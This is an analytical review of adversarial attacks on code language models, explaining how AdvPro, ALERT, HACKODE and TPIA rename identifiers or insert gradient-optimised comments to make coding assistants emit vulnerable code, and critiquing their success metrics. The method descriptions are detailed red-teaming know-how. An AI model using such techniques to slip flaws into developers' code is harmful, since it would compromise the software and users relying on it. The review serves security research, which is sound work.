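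An ASR of 39.3% corresponds to about 37 successful prompts per model, so small differences between models mean little. For the smaller PolyCoder, a single prompt changes the rate by 1.6 points. The prompts also differed between models, because each model had its own set of secure completions. This makes it hard to tell whether larger models are harder to attack. In the CodeGen2 family the rate falls steadily as the models get larger, but the largest CodeGen model has the highest rate in its family.

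ALERT's task was harder than AdvPro's in one respect, because its changes were meant to look natural. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as an attack on classifiers, such as models that label a function as vulnerable or safe. It needs only black-box access, including the model's confidence in its answer. To find new names for a variable, ALERT hides pieces of the name and has a language model fill them in from the context. It generates 60 candidates for each occurrence of the variable and keeps the 30 whose embeddings are most similar to the original's.

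ALERT also ranks variables by importance, but without gradients. It replaces each occurrence of a variable in turn with a marker for an unknown word, measures how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls, and adds up the drops. If confidence starts at 0.80 and falls to 0.75, 0.70 and 0.78 for a variable's three occurrences, the variable's importance is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.02, or 0.17. It therefore ranks ahead of a variable that appears once and causes a drop of 0.12. Unlike AdvPro's norm, ALERT's score for an occurrence can be negative, which happens when hiding the name raises the model's confidence in the correct label.

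ALERT then tries all 30 names for the most important variable and keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most, before moving on to the next variable. If this greedy search fails, a genetic algorithm recombines the best substitutions. The prompts in AdvPro's dataset contain 18 variable names on average. If ALERT could rename all 18, the greedy search would need up to 540 runs of the model, and the genetic algorithm, at its original settings, up to 5,760 more. AdvPro has at most 20 rounds, so it seems the saving could be much larger than four fifths. Perhaps AdvPro tries several edits in each round, or the adapted version of ALERT used smaller settings.

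In the original experiments, ALERT's success rate ranged from 8% to 77%, depending on the classifier and its task. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) measured an average of 20.32% over three tasks. That study also suggests a way to choose names without attribution scores. It found that the success of renaming depends on the type of statement a name appears in, and its own attack uses this to decide which names to try first.

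AdvPro differs from ALERT in how it finds places to edit, which edits it can make and whether new names have to fit the context, so comparing the two can't show how much each difference contributes. Most of AdvPro's advantage probably comes from being able to make more kinds of edits and use any name, since it still reached 35.1% when it chose locations at random.

### Which edits mattered

To see which edits mattered, Li and colleagues removed one level of rules at a time. Without renaming, the average ASR fell from 39.3% to 23.4%, and without block-level edits it fell to 22.2%. It fell much less without the rules for expressions (32.6%), simple statements (33.2%) or compound statements (33.7%).

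The results seem to show that the models are more sensitive to names, including function names, than to the form of a loop or a condition. The abstract concludes that code models focus on variable names but that other structures are "equally crucial". However, the only block-level rule adds aliases for imported functions, which introduces new names and leaves the rest of the program's structure unchanged. The 12 rules that do restructure expressions and statements had much smaller effects at each level.

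Part of the difference may reflect how often AdvPro can apply each rule. Almost every Python file has variables and imports, but many have no `assert` or `with` statement. Li and colleagues suggest this explanation, and also that models may be more sensitive to identifiers and function calls. Counting successes per attempted edit would help to separate the two explanations.

The five losses add up to 51.4 percentage points, more than the 39.3 points AdvPro could lose in total, so many successful prompts must have depended on more than one type of edit, unless chance explains the excess. AdvPro invents new names at random, so the same search could fail when repeated on a prompt where it first succeeded.

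### Would a human reader notice?

None of Li and colleagues' four research questions is about whether a developer would notice the edits. In their example of a rename, `elm` becomes `sijd`. Some other rules create variables with random names of up to 10 characters. A reader who saw several such names in an otherwise ordinary file would probably wonder where they came from.

Yang and colleagues ran the closest test with human readers, for ALERT. Four programmers rated renamed variables in 100 short C functions from 1 (very unnatural) to 5 (very natural). ALERT's names averaged close to 4. Names from MHM, an attack that picks them at random from a large list, averaged about 2. In one example, ALERT renamed `buffer` to `queue`, whereas MHM renamed it to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. Readers are unlikely to find AdvPro's names more natural than MHM's, because AdvPro uses meaningless random letters,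 while MHM's list at least consists of variable names.

Even ALERT's names may be less natural than this study suggests. In *Evaluate-and-Purify*, Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 rate renamed code on a similar five-point scale. ALERT's examples averaged 1.94 and MHM's 1.16. The team concluded that more than 80% of the examples from leading renaming attacks, including ALERT, were detectable. One low-scoring example changed `swapBlank` to `swapBlace`, which isn't a word, and renamed a method from `copy` to `create` although it still called a function for copying.

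The human and GPT-4 ratings are hard to compare directly. People rated only functions of up to 200 tokens, and judged whether the new name looked natural and kept the original meaning. GPT-4 was also asked to judge whether each name matched its role in the program and whether an experienced programmer would have chosen it. Raters in both studies could see the original code, which an ordinary reviewer of a new file could not. But both people and GPT-4 rated names chosen to fit the context above random ones, and AdvPro doesn't choose names to fit the context.

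Neither study tested aliases. An alias that nothing else in the file uses is dead code, meaning it has no effect on the result. *Cost-Effective Adversarial Attacks Against Code LLM With Model Attention* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 300 successful attacks that renamed identifiers with 300 that inserted dead code. The average edit distance from the original program was 0.05 for renaming and 0.38 for dead code. A one-line alias would change far less text than those dead-code insertions, but its odd purpose could still attract attention. Other rules, such as breaking a bracketed expression over two lines, produce code that would not look suspicious.

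This matters most for a third-party attacker, whose code might have to get past a reviewer. Yang and colleagues cite research on the Eclipse and Mozilla projects in which 21.7% of patches were rejected for bad names or breaking coding conventions. The random names and unexplained aliases that contribute most to AdvPro's success are also the edits most likely to fail such a review.

### Attention in place of gradients

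*Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (2023) distinguishes three families of methods for computing attribution scores. Gradient-based methods include the one AdvPro uses. Perturbation-based methods change the input and measure how the output changes, as ALERT does when it hides a variable. Self-attention-based methods use the weights that determine how much the model draws on each token when it processes another. An attacker can get these weights from a forward pass, without a backward pass, but still needs access to the model's internals.

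*On Extracting Specialized Code Abilities from Large Language Models* (2023) used attention to attack code summarisation before AdvPro appeared. The attack hides each token in turn, regenerates the summary and measures how much the attention scores change. It then applies semantics-preserving edits to the tokens that caused the largest changes, until the summary becomes badly wrong. The search runs on an imitation model trained to copy a larger model's abilities.

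*AACEGEN* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also uses attention instead of gradients, and draws on a library of edits for different kinds of code elements. It limits the number of edits per program, which is meant to keep the changes inconspicuous. AdvPro instead limits the number of rounds and targets a specific insecure line. AACEGEN looks more generally for changes that disrupt a model's predictions, and its abstract reports better results than three baselines on nine combinations of tasks and models.

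Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether attention is a good guide to which words to rename, though only on classifiers. They listed the five words the model weighted most heavily in each original program, then checked how many stayed on the list after a rename. Fewer stayed when the rename fooled the classifier. But in 2,848 cases, a failed rename had shifted attention more than a closely related successful one. The team examined 380 of these failures. In about 93% of them, the rename had lowered the model's confidence in the correct label, but not by enough to change its answer. In the other 7% or so, confidence in the correct label had risen.

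Sun and colleagues conclude that success depends on the direction of the attention shift, which AdvPro discards when it reduces each gradient to its norm. Sun and colleagues' program, AdvSel, estimates direction with a small classifier that predicts the correct label from the model's middle layer. A rename counts as a move in the right direction if it lowers the classifier's confidence, so "direction" here doesn't refer to a direction in the space of embeddings or attention scores. AdvSel ranks candidate renames by this estimate and by the size of the attention shift, combines the two rankings, and runs only the better half of the candidates through the rest of the model.

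Adding AdvSel to ALERT cut the number of full runs of the model by 43% on average and reduced the success rate by only 0.7 percentage points. Much of that saving may depend little on attention. When Sun and colleagues instead kept a random half of the candidates on one of the classifiers, CodeT5, ALERT's success rate was 0.4 to 3.1 points lower than with AdvSel, depending on the task. The ranking made more difference to an attack that chose its replacement names at random, as AdvPro does. That attack's success rate was 4.5 to 10.2 points lower with a random half than with the ranking.

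## How do token-gradient searches compose a comment that steers the generated code?

In searches that compose a comment, the attacker decides where the comment goes and uses gradients to help choose its words. AdvPro instead uses gradients to decide where to edit a program, then picks new names at random.

Comments don't affect what the program does, so the search can fill one with almost any token in the vocabulary. The main exceptions are tokens that would end the comment early, such as a line break in a one-line comment, because everything after them would be read as code. The model still processes a comment's tokens like the rest of the prompt, so they can change the probability of every token it writes afterwards.

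*Inducing Vulnerable Code Generation in LLM Coding Assistants* (2025) introduces HACKODE, which optimises a comment inside a correct piece of reference code. Another method, TPIA, generates a shorter comment that makes a model produce a specific snippet immediately after a specific piece of code. TPIA was called TAPI in an earlier version and is called ShadowCode in the newest one.

Both methods shortlist tokens by gradient and test them on the model, as GCG does. They differ in what they optimise for, where they start and how much of the comment they choose by gradient.

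| | HACKODE | TPIA |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | A vulnerable version of the reference code | A chosen snippet directly after a chosen piece of code |
| Where the text sits | A comment inside the reference code | A comment elsewhere in the code that the model reads |
| Constraints | The reference code stays correct | Length set in advance; two tokens come from the target code or the code just before it |
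| Starting point | Text that contains the difference between the safe and the vulnerable code | Random tokens, plus the two chosen ones |
| Inputs during the search | One fixed input, then three varied ones | A constructed program with five samples of unrelated code |
| Length of the search | About 179 iterations | Until a full pass over the comment changes nothing |
| Length of the comment | About 33 tokens | 12 tokens by default |

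### HACKODE and the reference code

Such text can reach a developer's model when a coding assistant adds outside code to the prompt. In HACKODE, the prompt contains the developer's question and a correct reference solution. The attacker wants the model to reproduce the solution with a flaw, such as a buffer overflow or an incomplete validation check.

In an invented example, the reference code fills a buffer and checks before each write that the index is smaller than the buffer's size. The vulnerable version also lets the index equal the size, so the program can write one place past the end. The two versions differ in a single comparison operator.

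HACKODE's search minimises the cross-entropy loss on the target code, defined at the start. This loss works well when the target differs only slightly from the reference code. Suppose the target has 40 tokens. The model assigns a probability of 0.99 to each of the 39 tokens it is copying from the reference code, and 0.05 to the faulty operator. The loss is then about 3.39, of which the operator contributes 3.00, so almost all of the gradient comes from the one token that decides whether the code is safe. If the search raises the operator's probability to 0.60, the loss falls to about 0.90.

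If the flaw is a missing check, the vulnerable code has no faulty token to make more likely. The decisive token is the first one after the place where the check would have been. The comment has to make the model go straight to the next statement, even though the reference code in its context has a check there.

In its first phase, HACKODE lowers the loss on one fixed input, with one question and one prompt template (the fixed wording that an assistant puts around the question and the reference code). The resulting comment may depend on details of that input and fail with a different question or template.

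The second phase shortlists tokens by summing the gradients from three varied inputs, as GCG does when it optimises one suffix for several prompts. The invented numbers below show the estimated change in loss for three candidate tokens at the same position.

| Candidate | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | −0.9 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| E | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| F | −1.8 | +0.2 | +0.3 | −1.3 |

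A search that used only input 1 would rank D above E. Summing over all three inputs reverses their order, because E helps on all three. But F ranks first, although it would raise the loss on two of them. A large drop in loss on one input can outweigh small increases on the others, so a low total doesn't guarantee that the comment works on every input.

Each extra input also adds computation, so it makes sense to start with one and add the others later. Early in the search, the comment is still poor, so almost any improvement is good enough.

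*Inducing Vulnerable Code Generation in LLM Coding Assistants* reports tests of four models on 35 programming problems covering five types of weakness. The models, two general language models and two code models, had between 7 and 15 billion parameters. The attack success rate averaged 84.29%, ranging from 77.14% on Llama2-7b to 94.29% on CodeLlama-7b.

Each of the 35 problems accounts for nearly three percentage points. The lowest and highest rates correspond to 27 and 33 successes, a gap of only six problems. Mistral-7b, the other general model, had 28 successes, so the average implies 30 for the remaining code model. The code models were somewhat easier to attack than the general ones (63 successes in 70 attempts, compared with 55). They may follow the code in their prompts more closely, but two models of each kind are too few to establish that.

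The searches took about 179 iterations. GCG's default is 500 steps, but the two are comparable only if both methods test a similar number of candidates per step. With GCG's default of 512 candidates per step, 179 iterations would take about 92,000 forward passes on a single input, and several times that in the phase with three inputs.

### TPIA's target position and constructed task

TPIA targets code completion, where the model continues a file from a given point. The attacker chooses a target position and the target code that should follow it. In one TPIA example, the position is the opening of a call that creates a cipher with the encryption algorithm DES. The target code selects ECB mode, which encrypts identical blocks of data identically and so leaves patterns visible. DES is obsolete, so even the safer completion would be weak encryption.

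To compute a loss on the target code, the search needs the code that comes before it. The attacker doesn't have the victim's file, so TPIA builds a stand-in with three parts.

1. The conditional code contains the imports and declarations without which the target code would make no sense. In the DES example, it imports the encryption library. A victim whose file doesn't use that library can't receive this particular flaw.
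2. The context code is unrelated to the target. It stands for whatever else the victim's file may contain. TPIA uses five different samples of it when computing gradients, much as HACKODE uses three inputs.
3. The position code comes last and stops exactly where the target code should begin.

The position code in the DES example also creates a variable called `iv`, for initialisation vector, a random starting value that the safer CBC mode requires and ECB doesn't. This variable makes CBC a more natural continuation, so the search has to find a comment that produces ECB anyway. A comment optimised without such a cue might fail if a victim's file contained one.

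HACKODE targets a model that answers requests about a piece of reference code, so it varies the question and the template. TPIA varies the surrounding code, because that is often all a completion model receives.

### TPIA's search loop

By default, TPIA optimises ten tokens, starting with random ones. At one position, it uses the gradient to shortlist the 400 tokens with the lowest estimated loss. It runs the model with each and accepts a replacement only if the loss falls. Then it recomputes the gradient at the next position. The search ends when a pass through all ten positions changes nothing.

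TPIA's search is closer to AutoPrompt than to GCG, which tests replacements drawn from all positions at each step. Unlike GCG's loss, TPIA's can't rise during a pass, because TPIA accepts only replacements that lower it. No single shortlisted replacement would improve the final comment, but a token outside the shortlist might, and so might two replacements that help only in combination.

A full pass tests 4,000 candidates, nearly eight times as many as one default step of GCG. On one RTX A6000 graphics card, a search took between half an hour and an hour for a model with two billion parameters, and two to three hours for models with six or seven billion.

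The shortlist of 400 covers about 0.16% of the 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary of CodeGemma, one of the models that TPIA's developers attacked. In their ablation tests, which change or remove one component at a time, a longer shortlist gave a higher ASR. They expect a shortlist as long as the vocabulary to work best. That would take 640 times as many tests, and the search would no longer need a gradient because it would try every token. TPIA uses the gradient to save computation, but the resulting shortlist leaves out some good replacements.

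### Weighting the first tokens of the target

TPIA's published loss differs from cross-entropy. If $x$ is the prompt including the comment, and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ are the tokens of the target code, the loss is

$$L(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log\bigl(1 - p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\bigr).$$

This loss falls as each probability approaches 1, which is what the attacker wants. But it falls most when likely tokens become even more likely, whereas cross-entropy falls most when unlikely tokens become more likely. The invented numbers below show how this can mislead a search. Lower is better for both losses.

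| Comment | First token | Second token | Third token | Cross-entropy | TPIA's basic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.32 | −9.32 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | −5.81 |

With comment 2, greedy decoding produces the whole target. With comment 1, it almost certainly starts with a different token, so the later probabilities of 0.99 never matter, because they are conditional on the first target token. Cross-entropy correctly ranks comment 2 above comment 1, but TPIA's basic loss ranks comment 1 higher.

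The gradient has the same bias. A model computes a raw score for every token and converts the scores to probabilities. If a target token has probability $p$, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's score has size $1 - p$ for cross-entropy and $p$ for TPIA's basic loss. Under comment 1, the first token would therefore account for 98% of the sum of these slopes in cross-entropy but less than 5% in TPIA's loss. If the developers' program follows the printed formula, the first token has the least influence on the search when its low probability is the obstacle.

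The developers noticed that a comment could have a low loss and still not work. They call this a distortion of the loss function and correct it with "forward reasoning enhancement", which gives extra weight to the first $h$ target tokens, where $h$ is 1 or 2. On the most natural reading of the formula, the default settings multiply the first token's term by 1.4 and the second's by 1.2, and leave the others at 1. The total is then scaled by a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking.

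In the toy case, comment 1 still ranks first after weighting and scaling, with a loss of −7.34 compared with −4.82 for comment 2. Ordinary cross-entropy would avoid this error without any extra weight.

Even with cross-entropy, the first token can deserve special treatment. Suppose one comment gives the target tokens probabilities of 0.45, 0.99 and 0.99, and another gives them 0.55, 0.75 and 0.75. The cross-entropy losses are 0.82 and 1.17, so the search would prefer the first comment. But if that comment gives some other token a probability of 0.50 in the first position, greedy decoding will never begin the target, whereas with the second comment it always will.

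The developers ablated this component on a single target, a destructive command that deletes files, because almost no ordinary program leads up to such a command. With the same keywords but no extra weight, the ASR stayed below 20%, even when the loss was lower than with the weight. With neither the extra weight nor any keywords, it was 0%. The developers conclude that the weighting mattered more than the keywords in this case. The effect is surprisingly large for weights of only 1.4 and 1.2, and it may be much smaller for other targets because this one was deliberately difficult.

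### Keywords that the gradient does not choose

The other two tokens in TPIA's default comment are keywords taken from the target code or the position code. Before each round of optimisation, the program tries the possible keywords with the current values of the other ten tokens and chooses the keywords that give the lowest loss. It then keeps them fixed while it optimises the other ten.

The program doesn't need a gradient to choose keywords because there are few enough to test directly. If the target and position code contained 20 different tokens, there would be 400 ordered pairs to try, compared with more than 65 billion if each of the two positions could hold any token in CodeGemma's vocabulary.

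The attack's developers include keywords because an odd string of tokens has trouble conveying a specific instruction. If the comment already contains part of a function's name, the remaining tokens only need to make the model use that function at the right point. The developers also want to keep the comment short and avoid a readable request for insecure code. They argue that starting from a plain sentence would achieve neither, because the sentence is long and the search tends to leave its most suspicious words in place.

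In the ablation tests, comments with two keywords could reach an attack success rate (ASR) above 95%. With one keyword, the rate was about ten points lower. Without keywords, the rate was hard to raise above 80%, even with a shortlist of 600 tokens.

### TPIA's results on open models

The developers tested TPIA with 13 objectives. Three were simple: using ECB mode, using the outdated SSL 3 protocol and running the destructive command. The other ten came from MITRE's 2023 list of the most common weaknesses among vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Four of those ten are memory errors, which they tested only in C and C++. The remaining nine objectives apply to C and C++, Python and Java. Counting C and C++ as one language, that makes 31 threat cases.

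For each case, the developers inserted the comment into programs from standard collections of coding problems. An attack counted as a success only if the model wrote code equivalent to the target at the intended position. The table gives average success rates for the three models. Google released the CodeGemma models, and CodeGeeX2-6b belongs to the model family that powers the CodeGeeX coding extension.

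| Model | No attack | Handwritten comment | GCG adapted to code | TPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma-2b | 12.2% | 18.3% | 44.6% | 82.0% |
| CodeGemma-7b | 8.4% | 26.2% | 43.4% | 86.6% |
| CodeGeeX2-6b | 15.0% | 11.2% | 41.9% | 84.9% |
| **Average** | **11.9%** | **18.6%** | **43.3%** | **84.5%** |

The models wrote the target code in 11.9% of cases without any attack, so TPIA added about 73 percentage points. With the same budget of 12 tokens, GCG added about 31. TPIA differs from the adapted GCG in several ways, including its keywords and the extra weight on the first tokens, so the comparison can't show which of them produced the other 41 points.

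Of the three models, CodeGemma-7b was the least likely to write the target code without an attack and the most likely to write it under attack. The developers suggest that a model that makes better use of its context is easier to steer with a comment. The idea is plausible, but the two CodeGemma models' rates under attack differ by less than five points, and no other pair in the test differs mainly in size.

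The surrounding code mattered more than the model. TPIA's rate was between 94.1% and 97.9% on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, but between 67.3% and 72.0% on the Java part of CodeXGLUE, which has longer and more complex programs. Language may explain part of this difference, since Python was the easiest language to attack. But TPIA also did worse on the Python part of CodeXGLUE than on any other Python collection. The developers conclude that a more complex context calls for a longer comment. A file in a large project usually has far more surrounding code than an MBPP problem, so the rates on real projects are probably lower than those on short exercises.

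The averages also give Python extra weight, because it accounts for four of the seven collections. If each language counted equally, the overall average would be about 82% instead of 84.5%. The reported test set size is 14,273 items, but that figure seems to count each program once for every objective. The C and C++ count is 2,132, which is 13 times the 164 problems in the collection used for those languages. By the same arithmetic, the total comes from about 1,500 programs.

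Although the average is near 85%, two other figures suggest that comments tend to work either nearly every time or rarely. The developers report that 77% of C and C++ cases had an ASR of at least 20%. They also add up the ASRs of all cases above 80% and divide by the total number of cases, which gives 0.76. At least 76% of cases must therefore have had an ASR above 80%, and because these were at most 77% of the total, they must have succeeded nearly every time to produce that figure. Another 23% succeeded less than 20% of the time, which leaves almost none in between.

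Python (0.92 and 0.87) and Java (0.78 and 0.74) show a similar pattern. Whether TPIA works thus depends heavily on the particular threat. An attacker who wants one specific flaw would probably find that the method produces it either reliably or hardly at all.

The developers also varied the comment's length from 2 to 20 tokens. Very short comments achieved an attack success rate of up to about 60%, and going beyond 80% took progressively more tokens. The default of 12 therefore balances reliability against the risk that somebody notices the comment.

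### Comments, names and strings

HACKODE's comments worked much better than changes to variable names. On Mistral-7b, *Inducing Vulnerable Code Generation in LLM Coding Assistants* reports an attack success rate of 80.00% for comments and 11.43% for variable names, or 28 problems compared with 4. That gap is far too large to be chance.

This seems to conflict with the results for AdvPro, which lost much of its success when Li and colleagues removed renaming. But AdvPro looks for prompts in which the secure and insecure completions are so close that a small change can reverse their ranking, and it can combine renaming with other edits. In HACKODE's setting, by contrast, the model is given correct code and must depart from it in one specific way.

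A name is also a poor place for a token-gradient search. It can't contain spaces, operators or brackets, which rules out much of the vocabulary at every token position, and it is usually much shorter than 33 tokens. HACKODE usually starts from the difference between the safe and vulnerable code, but that difference often consists of symbols a name can't contain. The low rate for names may therefore reflect a poorer starting text and a smaller choice of tokens as much as their location in the code.

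TPIA's results support that explanation. TPIA also placed the optimised text outside comments, in a variable assignment and in text that the program prints. Presumably the assignment stores the tokens as a string, which can contain almost anything.

| Where the text sits | C and C++ | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable assignment | 67.5% | 90.1% | 78.6% |
| Printed text | 65.0% | 83.0% | 66.5% |

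The reported losses compared with comments range from 5.6 to 14.6 percentage points, though these figures are approximate because the two losses for Java imply different rates for comments. All are small next to the drop of almost 69 points for variable names in HACKODE. Models seem to respond to optimised text in several parts of a program, provided the search can choose its tokens freely. Printed text has a different disadvantage for the attacker, because it changes the program's output and so isn't a semantics-preserving edit.

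### How much of the comment comes from the gradient?

HACKODE's starting text already contains the difference between the safe and the vulnerable code. In the buffer example, the faulty comparison would be in the comment before the search replaced any tokens. Language models often repeat text from their prompts, and in the tests of coding agents described earlier, insecure code nearby could make an agent's own code less secure without any optimisation. Some of HACKODE's 84.29% may therefore come from showing the model the flaw.

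The starting text is unlikely to explain all of the attack's success. If that text usually worked unaided, a search that checked for success as it ran would finish almost immediately, but the searches took about 179 iterations. The number of iterations doesn't show how much the gradient helped, though, because a search that tried random replacements and kept the helpful ones would also make progress from a good starting point. Measuring the gradient's contribution would need two more tests on the same 35 problems, one with the starting text unchanged and one with the same number of randomly chosen replacements.

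TPIA better shows what a search can do without such help, because ten of its tokens start at random. In the ablation tests, comments with no keywords reached rates of nearly 80%, so the gradient-guided search found most of an effective comment by itself. But the rate was 0% for the destructive command, so this doesn't hold for every target, at least without the extra weight on the first tokens.

The optimised tokens can be meaningful too. In one published comment, four of the five words are fragments of the target code or of the code just before it. HACKODE supplies only two keywords at the start, so at least some of those fragments must have come from the optimised part. The gradient apparently led the search towards the same kind of hint as the keywords.

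Handwritten comments in ordinary language were much less effective than optimised ones. In TPIA's tests, they could be more than twice as long, yet they raised the average rate only from 11.9% to 18.6%, and on CodeGeeX2-6b the rate fell. The tested models are designed to continue code and may have had little training in following instructions, so a readable request could work better on a chat model or an agent. On the models tested, the choice and order of the tokens surrounding the insecure code made a large difference, and mentioning that code was not enough by itself.

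## What counts as success, and what do the reported percentages mean?

The reported attack success rates are 39.3% for AdvPro, 84.29% for HACKODE and 84.5% for TPIA. The attacks can't be meaningfully ranked by these figures, because each study uses its own rules for deciding which completions are insecure and which attempts to count. Changing either rule can produce a very different percentage from the same model outputs.

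### Six ways to score a completion

Li and colleagues use the strictest rule, which requires an exact match with the vulnerable line. HACKODE compares the lines of the model's response with the correct reference code and checks whether they contain the intended flaw. *TPIA* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) requires the target code to follow directly after the target position. *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (Jenko, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) presents INSEC, which searches for comments without gradients, and scores its results with the static analyser CodeQL.

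In the table, a false positive is a harmless completion that the criterion counts as a successful attack, and a false negative is an insecure completion that it misses.

| Criterion | Typical false positive | Typical false negative |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a known vulnerable line | Code further down makes the line harmless | The model writes `eval(text)` and the stored line is `eval(val)` |
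| Text similarity | A safe line shares most of its wording with the vulnerable one | An insecure line resembles the fix |
| Appearance of the target code | The target code is in a branch that never runs | The model writes a different flaw, or the same one elsewhere |
| Static analysis | No outsider can reach the `eval()` call that the analyser flags | A permission check is missing, and the analyser has no rule for it |
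| Judgement by a language model | Safe code looks unusual | A reassuring comment misleads the judge |
| Tests of function and security | A security test fails because of an unrelated bug | No test triggers the flaw, or the function has the wrong name |

AdvPro's edits can cause false negatives. If AdvPro renames `val` to `sijd`, the vulnerable completion becomes `eval(sijd)`, which can match the stored line exactly only if the program also changes the name there.

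Static analysis can detect a flaw however the model writes the code. It works better in an attack study than in ordinary use, because the researchers already know which weakness to look for. Jenko and colleagues ran only the CodeQL queries for the targeted weakness, and in a manual check of 50 cases, 98% of the reported vulnerabilities were real. With so few cases, the true figure could be as low as about 90%. The check covers only false positives, so it doesn't show how many insecure completions CodeQL missed.

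INSEC uses simpler handwritten rules during the search and CodeQL only for the final results, so CodeQL may catch cases where the search exploited mistakes in those rules.

The choice of scorer can affect the reported percentage more than the attack does. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) applied several scorers to the same outputs from PromSec, which revises prompts to obtain more secure code. The static analysers CodeQL and Bandit flagged 1.5% and 19.3% of the outputs as insecure, while GPT-4o flagged 79.2%. Unit tests, which run the code and check its behaviour, classed 26.7% as insecure and another 60.0% as non-functional. An attack study that counted every flagged output as a success could have reported anything from 1.5% to 79.2%, depending on the scorer. PromSec is an extreme case, because it keeps revising until an analyser finds nothing.

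Two of PromSec's outputs show how such disagreements arise. One crashed because it called a method that the request object didn't have, yet CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all rated it secure. The other generated an encryption key correctly, but in a bare script instead of the function the task named, so the unit tests couldn't find the function and failed it. In an attack study, tests this strict would count working but insecure code as a failed attack.

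Combining scorers doesn't automatically solve the problem. Tessa and colleagues describe a rule under which code counts as secure only if it passes the unit tests, the GPT-4o check and both analysers. The combined rate therefore can't be higher than the lowest individual rate. Yet they report a combined rate of 15.5% for PromSec, whose outputs passed the unit tests only 13.3% of the time, so the published figure can't follow the rule as stated.

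Language-model judges are also common in jailbreak studies. When the attack is a comment, a judge that reads the whole file also reads the optimised text, which could influence its verdict. Removing the comment before judging would avoid this. Tessa and colleagues recommend testing judges against adversarial prompts and measuring their errors against other tools.

### Text similarity and one-character flaws

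To score completions that matched neither the vulnerable line nor the fix, Li and colleagues devised the Fuzzy Security Score (FS-score). It uses BLEU, a measure from machine translation that runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how many short sequences of words a text shares with a reference. If $\text{BLEU}_{sec}$ measures similarity to the fix and $\text{BLEU}_{vul}$ similarity to the vulnerable line, then

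$$\text{FS-score} = \frac{\text{BLEU}_{sec}}{\text{BLEU}_{sec} + \text{BLEU}_{vul}}.$$

A completion scores 1 if it exactly matches the fix and 0 if it exactly matches the vulnerable line. A completion with a BLEU of 0.6 against the fix and 0.9 against the vulnerable line scores 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.4. Li and colleagues average the scores for each type of weakness and treat an average above 0.5 as safe.

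The ratio doesn't show how similar the completion is to either line. BLEU scores of 0.06 and 0.09 also give 0.4, although a completion with those scores barely resembles the fix or the vulnerable line and may do something else.

A more serious problem is that one character can separate safe from unsafe code, as with the 0 or 1 that controls certificate verification. Suppose the fix and the vulnerable line each have 20 tokens and differ only in a comparison operator near the middle, which determines whether the program can write past the end of a buffer. The model writes the vulnerable operator but uses a different variable name later in the line. With standard BLEU, which compares sequences of one to four tokens, the completion scores about 0.86 against the vulnerable line and 0.71 against the fix. Its FS-score is 0.45. If the model had written the safe operator with the same new name, the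 FS-score would have been 0.55, only 0.10 higher.

Similarity can also fail to distinguish the safe version from the vulnerable one. For example, `if size > index:` is a safe way to write `if index < size:`, but it has the same tokens in common with that line as with the vulnerable `if index <= size:`. A measure based on shared sequences therefore rates it as equally close to both.

Across the eight most common types of weakness in the dataset, the published averages range from 0.46 to 0.61, with a mean of 0.52. These averages are hard to interpret because a value near 0.5 could come from an even mix of clearly secure and clearly insecure completions, or from many completions that the score can't classify.

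Li and colleagues acknowledge that text similarity can cause false positives and propose static analysis for future work. AdvPro's attack success rate doesn't depend on the FS-score, so these false positives mainly affect their comparison of how secure the models are without an attack.

### Which attempts are in the denominator?

AdvPro attacks only prompts that the model first completed securely, which for CodeGen-16B were 135 of the 544. Its ASR of 52.2% on that model therefore means about 70 successful attacks, or 13% of the full set. (No whole number of successes out of 135 gives 52.2%, so one of the published figures must be slightly off.) Across all 13 models, AdvPro changed about 483 of 7,072 completions (6.8%) to the vulnerable line.

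The 52.2% is the right figure for judging how easily the attack makes a model's secure completions insecure, and the 13% is right for estimating how much more insecure code the attack would produce. The 13% could be too low, because AdvPro didn't attack the prompts whose completions matched neither line. Some of those completions were probably secure and might also have become insecure.

For an attack that puts the same comment in every prompt, a study also has to count completions that change from insecure to safe. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 prompts safely and 40 insecurely. Adding a comment makes 30 of the safe completions insecure and 10 of the insecure ones safe. The ASR on initially safe prompts is 30 out of 60, or 50%, but the overall rate of insecure code rises by only 20 percentage points, from 40% to 60%.

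HACKODE's test on a real coding assistant has a similar flaw in its denominator, which leaves out the coding problems for which the search found no working comment. The assistant, built on the open-source application ChatChat, looked up reference solutions and passed them to Mistral-7b or CodeLlama-7b. *Inducing Vulnerable Code Generation in LLM Coding Assistants* reports success rates of 82.14% and 69.70%. These percentages match 23 of 28 and 23 of 33 comments, where 28 and 33 are the numbers of comments that had already worked during the search.

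| | Mistral-7b | CodeLlama-7b |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the main experiment | 35 | 35 |
| Comments that worked in the main experiment | 28 | 33 |
| Comments that also worked in the assistant | 23 | 23 |
| Reported rate in the assistant | 82.14% | 69.70% |
| Rate over all 35 problems | 65.7% | 65.7% |

CodeLlama's count is uncertain, because its rates for the five types of flaw add up to 22 successes instead of 23. With 22, its rate over all 35 problems would be 62.9%. With either count, most of the 12-point gap between the models disappears. The paper attributes the gap to the assistant's prompt template, which it says often made CodeLlama ignore the reference code. That may have happened, but the different denominators also contributed, because CodeLlama started with more working comments and so had more that could fail in the assistant.

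The same paper tested each working comment on five inputs with questions, instructions and templates that the search hadn't used. On average across four models, 83.58% of the comments worked on at least one input, but only 37.85% worked on all five. If problems without a working comment count as failures, those figures fall to 70.7% and 32.1%, so the same outputs could be reported as an 84% or a 32% success rate.

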